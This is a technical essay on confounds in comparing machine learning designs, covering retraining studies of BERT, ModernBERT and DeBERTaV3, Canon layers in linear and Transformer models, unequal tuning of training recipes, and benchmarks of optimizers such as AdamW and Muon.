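BERT's lead over ELMo fell from 8.8 points to 1.2, so masked prediction explains little of the original lead. ELMo gained 6.5 points from the larger corpus, the Transformer and whole-network fine-tuning together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Since switching from LSTMs to Transformers is a change of architecture, part of BERT's original lead may have come from its architecture, which GPT had already used.

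The 1.2-point gap probably understates BERT's advantage, because the new ELMo consists of two networks. Together they have twice as many parameters as BERT and take twice as much compute to pretrain and run. A fairer comparison would have used an ensemble of two BERTs or one BERT of twice the size, but Nityasya and colleagues report neither. However, an ensemble of two GPTs reading in opposite directions scored 0.7 points higher than an ensemble of two reading in the same direction, which suggests that reading both ways contributes to ELMo's score beyond the benefit of a second network.

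One number in the comparison with GPT looks wrong. The reported MNLI score for the retrained left-to-right GPT is 87.4, which is 2.9 points above the retrained BERT and higher than the published score of the larger BERT model (86.7). The right-to-left GPT scored 82.0, the ensemble of the two scored 83.7, and the ensemble of two left-to-right models scored 83.5. Combining a model that scores 87.4 with a similar one should not lower the score by about four points. The number could be a misprint for 82.4, which would fit the other results, but that is a guess.

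The reported 2.6-point gap between BERT and GPT depends on this number. If it were 82.4 instead, GPT's average would be 74.8 and the gap would be 3.3 points. Leaving out MNLI avoids the guess, and BERT then leads by 3.4 points on the other seven tasks, compared with 5.1 in the published results. Most of that narrowing came from BERT, which scored 1.2 points lower than the original when retrained, while GPT scored only 0.4 points higher. Nityasya and colleagues attribute GPT's improvement to the larger and better corpus, but GPT improved little when the doubtful score is excluded.

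The gap also depends on how long the models train. After 200,000 steps, BERT led GPT by only 0.5 points, so a study that stopped there would have reported a near tie. After a million steps, the lead was about 3 points. Nityasya and colleagues attribute the small early gap to the training objectives, since GPT learns from every token in a batch and BERT only from the 15% it has to predict.

Results can change even more at a much smaller scale. In *Benchmarking down-scaled (not so large) pre-trained language models*, Aßenmacher, Schulze and Heumann (2021) trained miniature models in the styles of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 on a corpus about 32 times smaller than BERT's. The models had about 3.5 million parameters each, excluding embeddings, and averaged 77.1, 72.9 and 63.6 respectively on the three largest GLUE tasks. Aßenmacher and colleagues suggest that the GPT-2 style needs more text than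 this corpus provides. The BERT style also did better than the RoBERTa style, which omits training to judge whether one passage follows another. RoBERTa's developers had found this training unnecessary in much larger models, and Nityasya and colleagues left it out for that reason. The miniature models also divided text into pieces differently, so the gap between the BERT and RoBERTa styles has more than one possible cause.

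### ModernBERT and DeBERTaV3

ModernBERT (2024) updates BERT's design for speed and longer texts. Its developers reported better scores than DeBERTaV3, a later version of DeBERTa, but did not disclose their training data. Antoun, Sagot and Seddah (2025), in *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?*, therefore trained ModernBERT on a public corpus of 275 billion French tokens. Two existing French models had used the same corpus: CamemBERTaV2, which has the DeBERTaV3 design, and CamemBERTv2, which has the older RoBERTa design. They also trained a second ModernBERT on a larger, more carefully filtered French corpus. They tuned the fine-tuning settings for every model and task, and averaged the results over five random seeds:

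| French task | RoBERTa design | DeBERTaV3 design | ModernBERT, same corpus | ModernBERT, filtered corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names in text | 91.99 | 93.40 | 92.03 | 91.80 |
| Question answering | 80.39 | 83.04 | 81.34 | 81.11 |
| Classifying product reviews | 95.07 | 95.63 | 95.18 | 95.04 |
| Recognising paraphrases | 92.00 | 93.06 | 92.79 | 92.55 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 81.75 | 84.82 | 83.28 | 83.66 |

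DeBERTaV3 scored higher than ModernBERT on every task. Its lead over the ModernBERT trained on the same corpus ranged from 0.3 points on paraphrases, within the variation between seeds, to 1.7 on question answering. This reverses the order ModernBERT's developers reported, so their result must have depended on something besides the design. The undisclosed data is an obvious possible cause, but the language and the tests also changed. In the French experiment, switching ModernBERT to the filtered corpus changed its scores on these measures by less than 0.4 points. Antoun and colleagues caution that the benchmarks may be too easy to show the benefit of better data.

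The experiment doesn't isolate DeBERTaV3's architecture, because the two models had different training objectives. ModernBERT predicted masked tokens, which made up 30% of the text. DeBERTaV3 used ELECTRA's objective of detecting replaced tokens, so it could learn from every token. Antoun and colleagues credit both its attention mechanism and this objective. Separating their effects would require training ModernBERT to detect replacements, or DeBERTaV3 to fill in masks. The comparison between ModernBERT and the RoBERTa design is closer to a test of architecture, since both learned from masked text. ModernBERT scored higher than the RoBERTa design on all five tasks, by 0.04 to 1.5 points.

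The amount of training also differed. ModernBERT processed 1 trillion tokens, more than three passes through the 275-billion-token corpus, in 1,300 GPU-hours. DeBERTaV3 made a single pass in about 2,700 GPU-hours. DeBERTaV3 learned more from less text but took about twice as much computing time and was more than seven times slower per token.

Antoun and colleagues did not compare the models using equal computing time, so we don't know which would do better under that condition. If speed stayed constant and the GPUs were of the same type, ModernBERT could process about 2.1 trillion tokens in 2,700 GPU-hours. Its question-answering score was still rising slowly late in training, so it might close some of the gap with DeBERTaV3 on that task, but its score for finding names had levelled off early. With 1,300 GPU-hours, DeBERTaV3 could process only about 130 billion tokens. It learned quickly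 enough that it might still do well, but testing a copy saved halfway through training wouldn't be fair if its learning rate was still high. Developers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which often improves the result. Antoun and colleagues trained each saved copy of ModernBERT on an extra 50 billion tokens so that they could do this.

GPU-hours also depend on the software. Much of ModernBERT's speed comes from a faster way of computing attention and from skipping the padding that makes short texts as long as the others in a batch. The DeBERTa software had neither feature at the time. A company choosing between the two programs should count the actual hours, but someone comparing the architectures would want equally efficient software for both.

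### Matching the loss

Researchers can also train each model to the same pretraining loss, however many steps that takes. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *How does Architecture Influence the Base Capabilities of Pre-trained Language Models?*, argue that matching loss is better for studying architecture than matching steps, parameters or compute. They think that if two designs learn from the same text with the same objective and predict it equally well, but one does better on other tasks, the difference probably comes from the architecture.

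Lu and colleagues made the feed-forward layers of BERT and GPT models eight times wider than usual. These layers process each word piece separately, whereas attention layers combine information from several pieces. When trained to a similar loss as ordinary models, the wide models did worse on most other tasks. Lu and colleagues concluded that the wide models relied too much on transforming individual pieces and too little on combining them. To check this, they moved part of the extra width into the attention layers. The more they moved, the better the models generally got at predicting text from unfamiliar sources.

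Comparing models at equal loss is a good way to study what they have learned beyond predicting their training text, but it ignores efficiency. A design that reaches the target loss in half the time gets no credit for its speed, and researchers stop its training early. When Lu and colleagues wanted to show that their improved design had a practical benefit in a 14-billion-parameter model, they also matched the parameters, compute and number of steps. Matching loss also can't show whether ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3 is better, because the loss for predicting masked tokens and the loss for detecting replaced tokens are not on the same scale.

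### When matched designs look alike

Retraining sometimes produces a tie, which can mean that the designs are equally good or that the experiment is too imprecise to show a difference. In Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) found such ties at a scale common in academic research, 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens. Changing only the random seed could shift a design's scores by 1 to 4 points on standard benchmarks, and by as much as 9 on one test of extracting information from documents. Most of the carefully tuned designs differed from one another by no more than this.

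Allen-Zhu then repeated the comparison at a much larger scale in Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2025). It covers 64 models with 1.3, 3 or 8 billion parameters, nearly all trained on 1 trillion tokens of filtered and partly rewritten web text. Training one 8-billion-parameter model cost roughly $100,000.

Sixteen of the runs test Canon layers, an addition that Allen-Zhu had introduced in Part 4.1. They give each token direct access to the three tokens before it. If *h*ₜ is the list of numbers that represents token *t* at some point in the network, a Canon layer replaces it with

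*h*′ₜ = *h*ₜ + *w*₀ ⊙ *h*ₜ + *w*₁ ⊙ *h*ₜ₋₁ + *w*₂ ⊙ *h*ₜ₋₂ + *w*₃ ⊙ *h*ₜ₋₃

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry, and the network learns the weights *w* during training. In a Transformer, these layers add at most 0.15% to the number of parameters.

Allen-Zhu compared Llama, a standard Transformer design, with and without Canon layers. The two models in each pair shared the same training text in the same order, random seed, learning rate, depth, width and evaluation program. Allen-Zhu trained each pair at two learning rates chosen from a wider search. Because Allen-Zhu invented Canon layers, it matters that the plain models were not weak. The plain 8-billion-parameter Llama averaged about 62.6 on ten benchmarks, compared with 60.1 for a similar Transformer that Nvidia trained on the same number of tokens from the same data.

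Besides the Canon layers, the models in each pair differed in how they represented the order of tokens. Llama does this by rotating parts of the vectors that its attention compares. The Canon version applied this rotation to only a quarter of the usual dimensions, because Canon layers already supply some information about nearby order. The measured gain therefore reflects the combined effect of adding Canon layers and reducing the rotation.

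A shared random seed doesn't always give two designs the same starting point. In *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), researchers used the same seed to build one network with certain position-related parts of the attention mechanism and one without them. Of the 140 parameter blocks the networks shared, 53 started with different values because the program used its random numbers in a different order. The experiment seemed to show that removing the parts changed how much the model benefited from a certain treatment of its training data, with an estimated interaction of −0.69. When the researchers copied the shared starting values from one network to the other, the estimate became +0.07, which they could not distinguish from zero. The smaller network still performed worse overall, so only the conclusion about the interaction had depended on the starting values.

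The choice of random seed can distort a comparison even between well-matched models. In *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026), one seed favored one version of the design and hurt the other, which exaggerated the gap between them. Allen-Zhu used a single seed for each pair in Part 4.2 because repeating the largest runs was too expensive, but the two learning rates give some protection against a lucky run.

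### What the larger runs found

Canon layers improved Llama in every setting, raising its average over 13 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.5 points and its MMLU score by 1.3 to 2.9 points. In each setting, the worst Canon run had a higher 13-benchmark average than the best plain run. At 8 billion parameters, the Canon version reached the plain version's final MMLU score with about 28% fewer tokens. The tie in the smaller study therefore didn't mean that Canon layers were useless. The larger runs used at least ten times as much text, and better text, and Allen-Zhu can't say which of these made the difference visible.

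The other 48 runs compare linear models. A Transformer keeps information about every earlier token and looks back at all of it, so each new token takes more work as the text gets longer. A linear model stores its past in a memory of fixed size. In gated linear attention (GLA), each new token updates the memory *S* by

*S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁ Diag(αₜ) + *v*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ

The factors αₜ make old information fade, and the last term stores a value *v*ₜ under a key *k*ₜ. Gated DeltaNet (GDN) uses a more elaborate rule:

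*S*ₜ = αₜ*S*ₜ₋₁ + βₜ(*v*ₜ − αₜ*S*ₜ₋₁*k*ₜ)*k*ₜᵀ

Before it stores a value, GDN checks what the memory already holds under that key and writes only the correction, with a strength βₜ.

The usual versions of GLA and GDN differ in more than this rule. GDN's memory is one and a half times as large, and the two designs divide their parameters differently between the memory layer and the rest of each block. Allen-Zhu gave them equal memories, the same division of parameters and identical batches of text, and shrank the output gate in both, which freed parameters for other parts of the memory layer. Allen-Zhu also matched Mamba2, another linear model, in the same way. Mamba2 normally has two memory layers per block and no feed-forward layer, so Allen-Zhu replaced one memory layer with a feed-forward layer. The Mamba2 results therefore apply to this altered version and may not hold for the standard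 one.

| Average on 13 benchmarks, without → with Canon layers | 1.3 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (Transformer) | 57.7 → 58.9 | 62.3 → 63.8 | 66.9 → 67.7 |
| GLA, improved version | 56.9 → 59.7 | 63.0 → 64.2 | 67.6 → 68.0 |
| GDN, improved version | 58.0 → 59.4 | 63.7 → 64.2 | 68.0 → 68.2 |
| Mamba2, altered version | 58.1 → 58.1 | 62.4 → 63.6 | 67.3 → 67.2 |

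Without the added Canon layers, GDN led GLA by 1.1, 0.7 and 0.4 points at the three sizes. With them, the difference was at most 0.3 points, and the two models' training losses almost coincided. Allen-Zhu concludes that GDN's correction rule may mainly help the model use nearby tokens, which Canon layers do more simply. The benchmark averages fit this explanation well, although GDN kept a 1-point lead on MMLU at the largest size. The comparison also shows that two designs matched on data, memory and compute can still differ in a small component that no one intended to test. Mamba2 and GDN normally include a layer that mixes neighbouring tokens, which the original GLA and most Transformers lack. In Part 4.1, removing that layer from Mamba2 lowered its performance to the level of the original GLA.

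The identical batches also let Allen-Zhu check the matching afterwards. Models trained on the same text in the same order show small rises and falls in loss at the same points in training. One GDN run's loss stopped rising and falling with the others after about 50 billion tokens, and Allen-Zhu concluded that its data order had probably changed when the run resumed after an interruption.

### Differences that the benchmarks missed

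In the table, GLA and GDN with Canon layers score higher than either version of Llama at every size. This comparison was less strict than the one among the linear models. The Transformers trained on shorter passages at the two smaller sizes, used larger batches and took a third to half as many steps for the same number of tokens. According to Allen-Zhu, these differences favour the linear models.

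A simple memory test gave the opposite ranking. The model reads five sentences that each state a person's birth year, scattered through unrelated text, and then has to give the first person's year. Without the unrelated text, every model got at least 99% right. With 500 tokens of it, the Transformers still scored at least 99.5%, while the linear models scored between 72% and 98%. With 2,000 tokens, the best linear model of the largest size scored 68.2%, while both Transformers scored more than 97%. The passage fit within the context length used to train all the models, and a linear model's memory is far larger than five names and years require. Allen-Zhu therefore thinks that linear models can store this information but are slow to learn how.

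A standard test of the same ability had not revealed the problem. The test requires a model to find an artificial sentence about a "special magic number" in a long text, and the linear models did this almost perfectly in short passages. Allen-Zhu suggests that such a sentence is easy to remember because it stands out, whereas a birth year looks like ordinary text. Matching the training conditions is not enough if the test doesn't measure the ability in which the designs differ.

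A test can also be too hard. In another task, the model learns three people's birth years and reads that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three. It then has to give the birth year of someone in the second group without writing out any steps. Guessing among the three years would give 33% accuracy. Even at 8 billion parameters, only the Transformers did clearly better, at about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu added 500 tokens of unrelated text.

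Allen-Zhu instead trains much smaller models on artificial tasks that each require one skill. In one task, the model reads a shuffled list of links between items and has to name the item a given number of links away from a starting item. A program can generate unlimited examples, so even models with fewer than 100 million parameters can learn the skill. When every design had Canon layers, Transformers could follow two to four times as many links as linear models, while linear models stored about 40% more facts per parameter. Each run costs between a hundredth and a thousandth as much as a large run.

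The small experiments correctly predicted that Canon layers would help Llama and that GLA would catch up with GDN. Their prediction about long chains of reasoning is still unconfirmed in models trained on ordinary text, because none of the large models learned to follow even two links reliably. Architectures that differ on an artificial task might still perform alike in practice if ordinary text seldom requires the skill that the task tests.

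### How much the recipe can explain

The 64 runs compared architectures under a nearly fixed recipe. Wightman and colleagues instead kept the ResNet-50 architecture fixed and improved the recipe. *Revisiting ResNets* (Bello, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) did the same with ResNet-200, a deeper version of that image-recognition network. Better training raised its ImageNet accuracy from 79.0% to 82.2%, and two small architecture changes then raised it to 83.4%, so training supplied about three-quarters of the total gain. The better training also took more compute, because the number of passes through the training images rose from 90 to 350.

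Bello and colleagues added one ingredient at a time, and the apparent value of each depended on which ones were already there. Longer training lowered accuracy by 0.5 points because the network overfitted. It helped only after they added techniques that limit overfitting. One of these techniques, dropout, lowered accuracy by 0.3 points until they reduced the weight decay, which raised accuracy by 1.5 points. The two architecture changes came last and added 1.2 points under the improved recipe, but they might have added more or less under the old one.

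More recent evidence suggests that architecture matters more, at least on small tasks. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026), a language model proposes network designs and training recipes for a given task, and a conventional search program then refines the best design. To test whether the recipes explained the gains, Jeong and colleagues kept the language model's first design fixed and tuned only its recipe over 160 trials. A search that could also change the architecture gave better results on five of six tasks with the same number of trials. On CIFARTile, which uses images arranged in two-by-two grids, tuning the recipe lowered the error rate from 69.6% to 57.2%, while the wider search lowered it to 11.2%.

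This is good evidence that a better recipe could not have rescued the first design, but it doesn't measure the effect of architecture alone. The wider search tuned the recipe as well, and a poor first design leaves more room for improvement. Jeong and colleagues therefore also retrained their final networks with the fixed recipe of an earlier search method, einspace. Their networks still did better than einspace's on four of the six tasks:

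| Error rate (%) | einspace's network and recipe | New network, einspace's recipe | New network and recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFARTile | 37.24 | 17.99 | 8.48 |
| Chesseract (outcomes of chess games) | 38.14 | 30.79 | 31.39 |
| Spherical (images projected onto a sphere) | 66.37 | 58.83 | 38.71 |
| Language | 2.08 | 1.81 | 0.49 |

The architecture's share of the gain varies by task. On CIFARTile, the new architecture lowered the error by 19 points and the new recipe by another 10. On Chesseract, the whole gain came from the architecture. On Spherical, the architecture accounted for 8 points and the recipe for 20, although the final result came from one of the best of ten random seeds. On Language, most of the gain also came from the recipe. On the other two tasks, einspace's networks did better when both used its recipe.

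These tasks are much smaller than language-model pretraining, so the proportions may not carry over. The table also lacks results for einspace's networks trained with the new recipes. Jeong and colleagues developed each new network together with its own recipe, so einspace's recipe may have suited the new networks poorly and made the architecture's contribution look smaller than it was.

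## Unequal tuning, and why one shared recipe is not neutral

When two architectures share a recipe, someone has usually developed that recipe for one of them. Wightman and colleagues measured how much this matters with ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a Transformer for images with about the same number of parameters. They put considerable effort into finding the best recipe for each network, keeping the batch size and the 300 passes through the training images the same. Then they trained both networks with both recipes. They tested them on the usual ImageNet photographs and on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of 10,000:

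| Accuracy (%) | ImageNet, ResNet-50's recipe | ImageNet, DeiT-S's recipe | ImageNet-V2, ResNet-50's recipe | ImageNet-V2, DeiT-S's recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9 | 79.2 | 67.9 | 67.9 |
| DeiT-S | 79.6 | 80.4 | 68.1 | 69.2 |

On ImageNet, ResNet-50 beats DeiT-S by 0.3 points when both are trained with ResNet-50's recipe, and loses by 1.2 when both are trained with DeiT-S's. A researcher who ran only one of these comparisons could have published either ranking in good faith, depending on the recipe. On ImageNet-V2, DeiT-S leads under both recipes, but by 0.2 points under one and 1.3 under the other.

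ResNet-50's win over DeiT-S is less certain than its loss. Wightman and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with its own recipe from 100 random seeds, and its accuracy averaged 79.72% with a standard deviation of 0.10. The run in the table scored slightly above that average, and an average run would have led DeiT-S by only about 0.1 points. DeiT-S's 1.2-point lead under the other recipe is much too large to come from the seed. The choice of recipe therefore determines whether the comparison shows a near tie or a clear lead for DeiT-S.

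A common-protocol comparison trains all models with the same recipe and settings, which holds *T* fixed in the formula accuracy = *f*(*A*, *T*, *N*). A best-against-best comparison trains each model with the recipe tuned for it, under an equal tuning budget, and so uses the best *T* for each *A*. Here DeiT-S wins the best-against-best comparison by 80.4 to 79.9. A common protocol shows what happens if a developer swaps the network and changes nothing else. The best-against-best result is more useful to someone who is choosing an architecture and will tune whatever they choose.

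A shared recipe can distort results by several points. Wightman and colleagues applied their longest recipe, which took ResNet-50 to 80.4%, unchanged to other networks. ViT-B, a larger image Transformer, fell from a published 81.8% to 80.4%, and EfficientNet-B4 fell from 82.9% to 81.6%. ViT-B's published score was 5.7 points above an earlier published ResNet-50 score of 76.1%, but the two networks tied under the recipe tuned for ResNet-50. The published gap makes ResNet-50 look too weak because its old recipe was poor, while the tie makes ViT-B look too weak. Even ResNet-152, a deeper network in the same family as ResNet-50, needed different settings. Its accuracy rose from 81.8% to 82.4% when Wightman and colleagues strengthened the techniques that limit overfitting in their 300-pass recipe.

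Common protocols are still useful if researchers limit their conclusions to the settings they tested. In *Growing Transformers*, Bochkov (2025) trained language models by adding layers in groups and freezing the earlier ones, which reduces the memory needed for training. He compared them with models whose layers all trained together, and called this a "common-protocol comparison, not a best-vs-best comparison" because he had not tuned the settings for each method. He measured perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss per token, so lower is better. The growing model had 105.0 million parameters in training at a time and reached a perplexity of 4.12, while the comparable ordinary model had 180.5 million and reached 3.71. Tuning both could widen or narrow this gap, and Bochkov concluded only that the method trades some quality for memory under these settings.

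### How tuning reversed a ranking of recurrent networks

Unequal tuning misled language-model researchers even before BERT. The standard language model then was the LSTM, a recurrent network introduced in 1997 and later used in the original ELMo. By 2017, researchers had published better results with newer designs, including the Recurrent Highway Network (RHN) and NAS, which was found by automated search.

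Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, retuned all three designs. They gave each the same number of parameters and used an automatic tuner to choose the learning rate, the weight decay, the strength of several kinds of dropout, and how to divide the parameters between the embeddings and the rest of the network. These are the results on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of news text:

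| Test perplexity (lower is better) | Earlier published result | Retuned, 24 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 (28 million parameters) | 58.3 |
| RHN | 65.4 (24 million) | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 (25 million) | 59.7 |

The LSTM went from last to first, improving by 10.7 points, compared with 3.2 for the RHN and 4.3 for NAS. Its 1.4-point lead over NAS is slightly above the 1.0 that Melis and colleagues considered robust to random variation. However, the LSTM had an advantage in the search, because they tried it with one, two and four layers and NAS with only one. With one layer each, the two designs effectively tied, at 59.5 and 59.7. The evidence that LSTMs were as good as the newer designs is therefore stronger than the evidence that they were better.

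Reusing settings from another dataset, as earlier papers commonly did, also worsened scores. A one-layer LSTM with the best Penn Treebank settings scored 76.3 on WikiText-2, a dataset about twice as large, and improved to 65.9 after retuning. That 10.4-point difference is larger than the gaps between the retuned LSTM, NAS (69.8) and the RHN (75.6).

Melis and colleagues could not rule out that their setup favoured LSTMs. They thought it more likely that the RHN had improved less because its inventors had already tuned it thoroughly, which they called "nearly unavoidable during model development". Their own tuning took about 1,500 trials for a typical model. A simple grid with five values for each of six settings would have needed 5⁶ = 15,625. (The paper gives nearly 8,000, because it calculates 6⁵ instead.)

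An equal budget can also be too small for every model. On Enwik8, a much larger text that models predict one character at a time, Melis and colleagues could run only about a tenth of the training used for the original RHN. The LSTM and the RHN tied at 1.30 bits per character, another measure of prediction error, while the published RHN had reached 1.27. *An Analysis of Neural Language Modeling at Multiple Scales* (2018) likewise notes that tuned LSTMs had beaten more complex designs on modest datasets, but that researchers had not yet repeated this success on larger ones.

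### Optimizers and the weak AdamW baseline

Today the best measurements of unequal tuning come from research on optimizers. An optimizer is part of the recipe, not the architecture, but comparing two of them raises the same problem, because each needs its own settings. The standard choice for nearly a decade has been AdamW, which updates each parameter *w* by

*w* ← *w* − η *m* / (√*v* + ε) − ηλ*w*

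Here *m* is a running average of the parameter's gradient, *v* is a running average of the squared gradient, η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Newer optimizers such as Muon, SOAP, Shampoo and Kron treat the parameters of a layer as a matrix instead of adjusting each one separately. If the running average of the gradient matrix is *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, Muon updates the layer with approximately *UV*ᵀ. Removing Σ gives every direction in the matrix the same weight, so a few strong directions don't dominate the update.

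Many papers have claimed that a new optimizer trains language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2026, first released in 2025), Wen, Hall and colleagues tested eleven optimizers on models with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. They trained each model on one to eight times the "Chinchilla" amount of text, a common standard of about 20 tokens per parameter.

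Wen and colleagues tuned the optimizers in three phases:

1. At six combinations of model size and training length, they started from settings close to those in each optimizer's original paper. They changed one setting at a time, tried every value on a list, and adopted a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They repeated this until no change helped.
2. They identified the settings whose best value depended on model size or training length, and retuned only those at six larger or longer combinations. AdamW had four such settings (learning rate, warm-up, weight decay and batch size), while Muon had only the learning rate.
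3. They fitted a formula to the best values and used it to predict the settings for 1.2 billion parameters. As a check, they ran a full search for AdamW at that size, and the predicted settings came within 0.003 of the best loss.

Wen and colleagues found that the usual AdamW baseline was badly tuned. Several of the papers had taken their settings from GPT-3's recipe, and for a model with about 100 million parameters, retuning the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast. A new optimizer that is twice as fast as the untuned baseline may therefore be no faster than a tuned AdamW. Against Wen and colleagues' own tuned baseline, no rival was more than 1.4 times as fast. At 1.2 billion parameters, the speedup fell to about 1.1 times and no longer came with better benchmark scores. After the longest runs, AdamW averaged 67.15 on ten tasks and Muon 66.98. SOAP's developers, who were among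 the few to tune AdamW separately, had claimed a speedup of 1.4, one of the claims closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

Using the same settings for every optimizer would not have been fair either. The best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW, 0.5 for Kron and 0.6 for Lion. In one experiment, doubling SOAP's learning rate from its best value erased SOAP's lead over the optimizer MARS.

Even a well-tuned baseline can give a result that doesn't hold in other training setups. The developers of Sophia, another optimizer, had tuned AdamW's learning rate properly. But Wen and colleagues found that the developers' program did not fully shuffle the training text, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than usual. With proper shuffling, Sophia had no significant advantage over AdamW on models below 500 million parameters.

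### A benchmark with a different winner

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, also tuned their optimizers extensively, training 2,900 models in about 30,000 GPU hours. At 720 million parameters, AdEMAMix, which adds a slower running average to AdamW, and MARS, which is designed to reduce gradient noise, performed best. Wen and colleagues did not test AdEMAMix, but found Muon better than MARS.

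Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement largely to batch size. Wen's team used at least 400,000 tokens per training step, while Semenov's team did its most thorough tuning with about 20,000 to 130,000. Small batches give noisier gradients, which should favour optimizers that average the noise out, such as MARS. But the results from Semenov's team don't fit this explanation well. MARS did poorly with the smallest batches and improved as the batches grew, and its clear lead over Muon came with batches of a million tokens.

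Wen and colleagues' second explanation, that Semenov and colleagues set learning rates too low, is more convincing. Wen and colleagues found that rates of 0.004 to 0.008 worked best for their 520-million-parameter models. Semenov and colleagues used 0.001 to 0.002 for their larger models, and carried some of these values over from smaller ones. Their own data suggest that this range was too low. When they tried five learning rates on a small model, SOAP and their version of Muon did best at 0.002, the highest rate they tried, so the best rate may be higher. They also chose most settings in runs of about the Chinchilla length and reused them for longer ones. When they retuned the small model for a run eight times as long, SOAP and Muon came closer to AdEMAMix.

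Semenov and colleagues also found a reversal between two optimizers, similar to the one between ResNet-50 and DeiT-S. Earlier researchers had compared SOAP with AdamW by giving both the defaults of a popular training program, which included a very small weight decay, a learning rate that fell only to 10% of its peak, and an extra penalty in the loss. SOAP performed better. Semenov and colleagues gave both optimizers a larger weight decay, let the learning rate fall to 1% of its peak, and dropped the penalty, and AdamW performed better.

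Ranganath's survey *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) adds numerical precision, hardware and the learning-rate schedule to the list of differences between optimizer papers. A reported gain may therefore come from a better optimizer, a poorly tuned baseline or more efficient software.

### Calculating the settings for larger models

Nobody can afford 1,500 trials of a very large model, so developers tune a small model and use its settings to calculate those for the large one, a method called hyperparameter transfer. Qiu, Chen and colleagues argued in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (December 2025) that poor transfer was probably the main reason studies disagreed about Muon and related optimizers.

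Their rule for the learning rate extends a method called μP, short for maximal update parametrization. μP is designed so that one training step changes each layer's output by about the same amount however wide the network is. Suppose a layer takes in *d*_in numbers of typical size 1. AdamW changes every weight by a similar amount. Because these changes tend to line up with the input, their effects add up, and the change in each output grows in proportion to *d*_in. The learning rate therefore has to shrink in proportion to 1/*d*_in.

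Muon's matrix *UV*ᵀ instead preserves the length of vectors that line up with it, so an input of length about √*d*_in changes the output by a vector of about the same length. Each of the *d*_out output numbers then typically changes by about √(*d*_in/*d*_out), so the learning rate should be proportional to √(*d*_out/*d*_in). When a hidden layer's input and output both double in width, AdamW's learning rate should halve and Muon's should stay the same, so no single adjustment is right for both.

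The second rule concerns weight decay, which in the AdamW formula shrinks the weights by the fraction ηλ at each step. Qiu and colleagues found that when the amount of training text grows with the model, this fraction should fall as 1/width, both for AdamW and for the matrix-based optimizers they tested. AdamW's learning rate η already falls as 1/width, so a constant λ gives the right result. Muon's learning rate for hidden layers doesn't fall, so a constant λ shrinks the weights of wide models too quickly. Keeping λ at its usual value for both optimizers therefore favours AdamW more and more as models grow.

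With both rules, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at every size from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When Qiu and colleagues instead kept the learning rate and weight decay constant, the advantage quickly disappeared as models grew. When they scaled both of Muon's settings as 1/width, which works well for AdamW, Muon's speedup fell below 1.1 at the largest size.

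This is good evidence that the gains need not shrink, at least up to 1.4 billion parameters. Qiu and colleagues tried doubling and halving the calculated learning rate and weight decay on the larger models for all four optimizers, and the results were no better. At 1.2 billion parameters, Wen and colleagues ran a full search only for AdamW, so they showed that the baseline was well tuned but not that Muon was. However, Qiu and colleagues trained for only 20 tokens per parameter, whereas Wen and colleagues trained for up to eight times as many. The result from Qiu and colleagues therefore doesn't rule out a smaller gain in long runs.

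A follow-up, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), also traced much of the shrinking gain to weight decay. Its method, Hyperball, replaces weight decay by holding the overall size of each weight matrix and each update constant. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with ordinary weight decay was about 10% faster than AdamW, and Muon with Hyperball was 20 to 30% faster, with the gain growing in longer runs. With Hyperball, the best learning rate also varied less with model size, changing by a factor of about 1.4 across the depths tested, compared with about 3 for AdamW and 4 for Muon with weight decay.

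The 20 to 30% figure compares Muon with Hyperball to AdamW without Hyperball, so it combines the effects of two changes. Results from a public contest give some idea of their separate effects. Participants train a small model to a fixed loss in as few steps as possible. AdamW took 5,625 steps and Adam with Hyperball took 4,875, while Muon took 3,325 with or without Hyperball. The losses at those points differ slightly, but most of Hyperball's benefit in this contest went to Adam. A fair test of Muon should therefore apply the same constraint to Adam.

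Wen and colleagues had predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. In the follow-up, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with Muon and Hyperball reached a final loss 0.04 lower than the AdamW version. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand and again changed two things at once. Several leading developers have since adopted Muon. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models pretrained with it. This shows that Muon works at very large scale, but not how much faster it is than an equally well-tuned AdamW.

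### When tuning is sufficient

Tuning error has to be much smaller than the gain a study is meant to measure. Qiu and colleagues point out that a language model's loss falls very slowly with compute, roughly as compute to the power −0.05, so a 2% difference in loss corresponds to about a 40% difference in compute. By the same formula, the disputed difference between a 1.4-fold and a 1.1-fold speedup is about 1.2% of the loss, or 0.036 when the loss is 3. In one of the searches by Wen and colleagues, two ordinary changes to the AdamW recipe, lengthening the warm-up and halving the batch size, lowered the loss by about as much, from 3.298 to 3.263.

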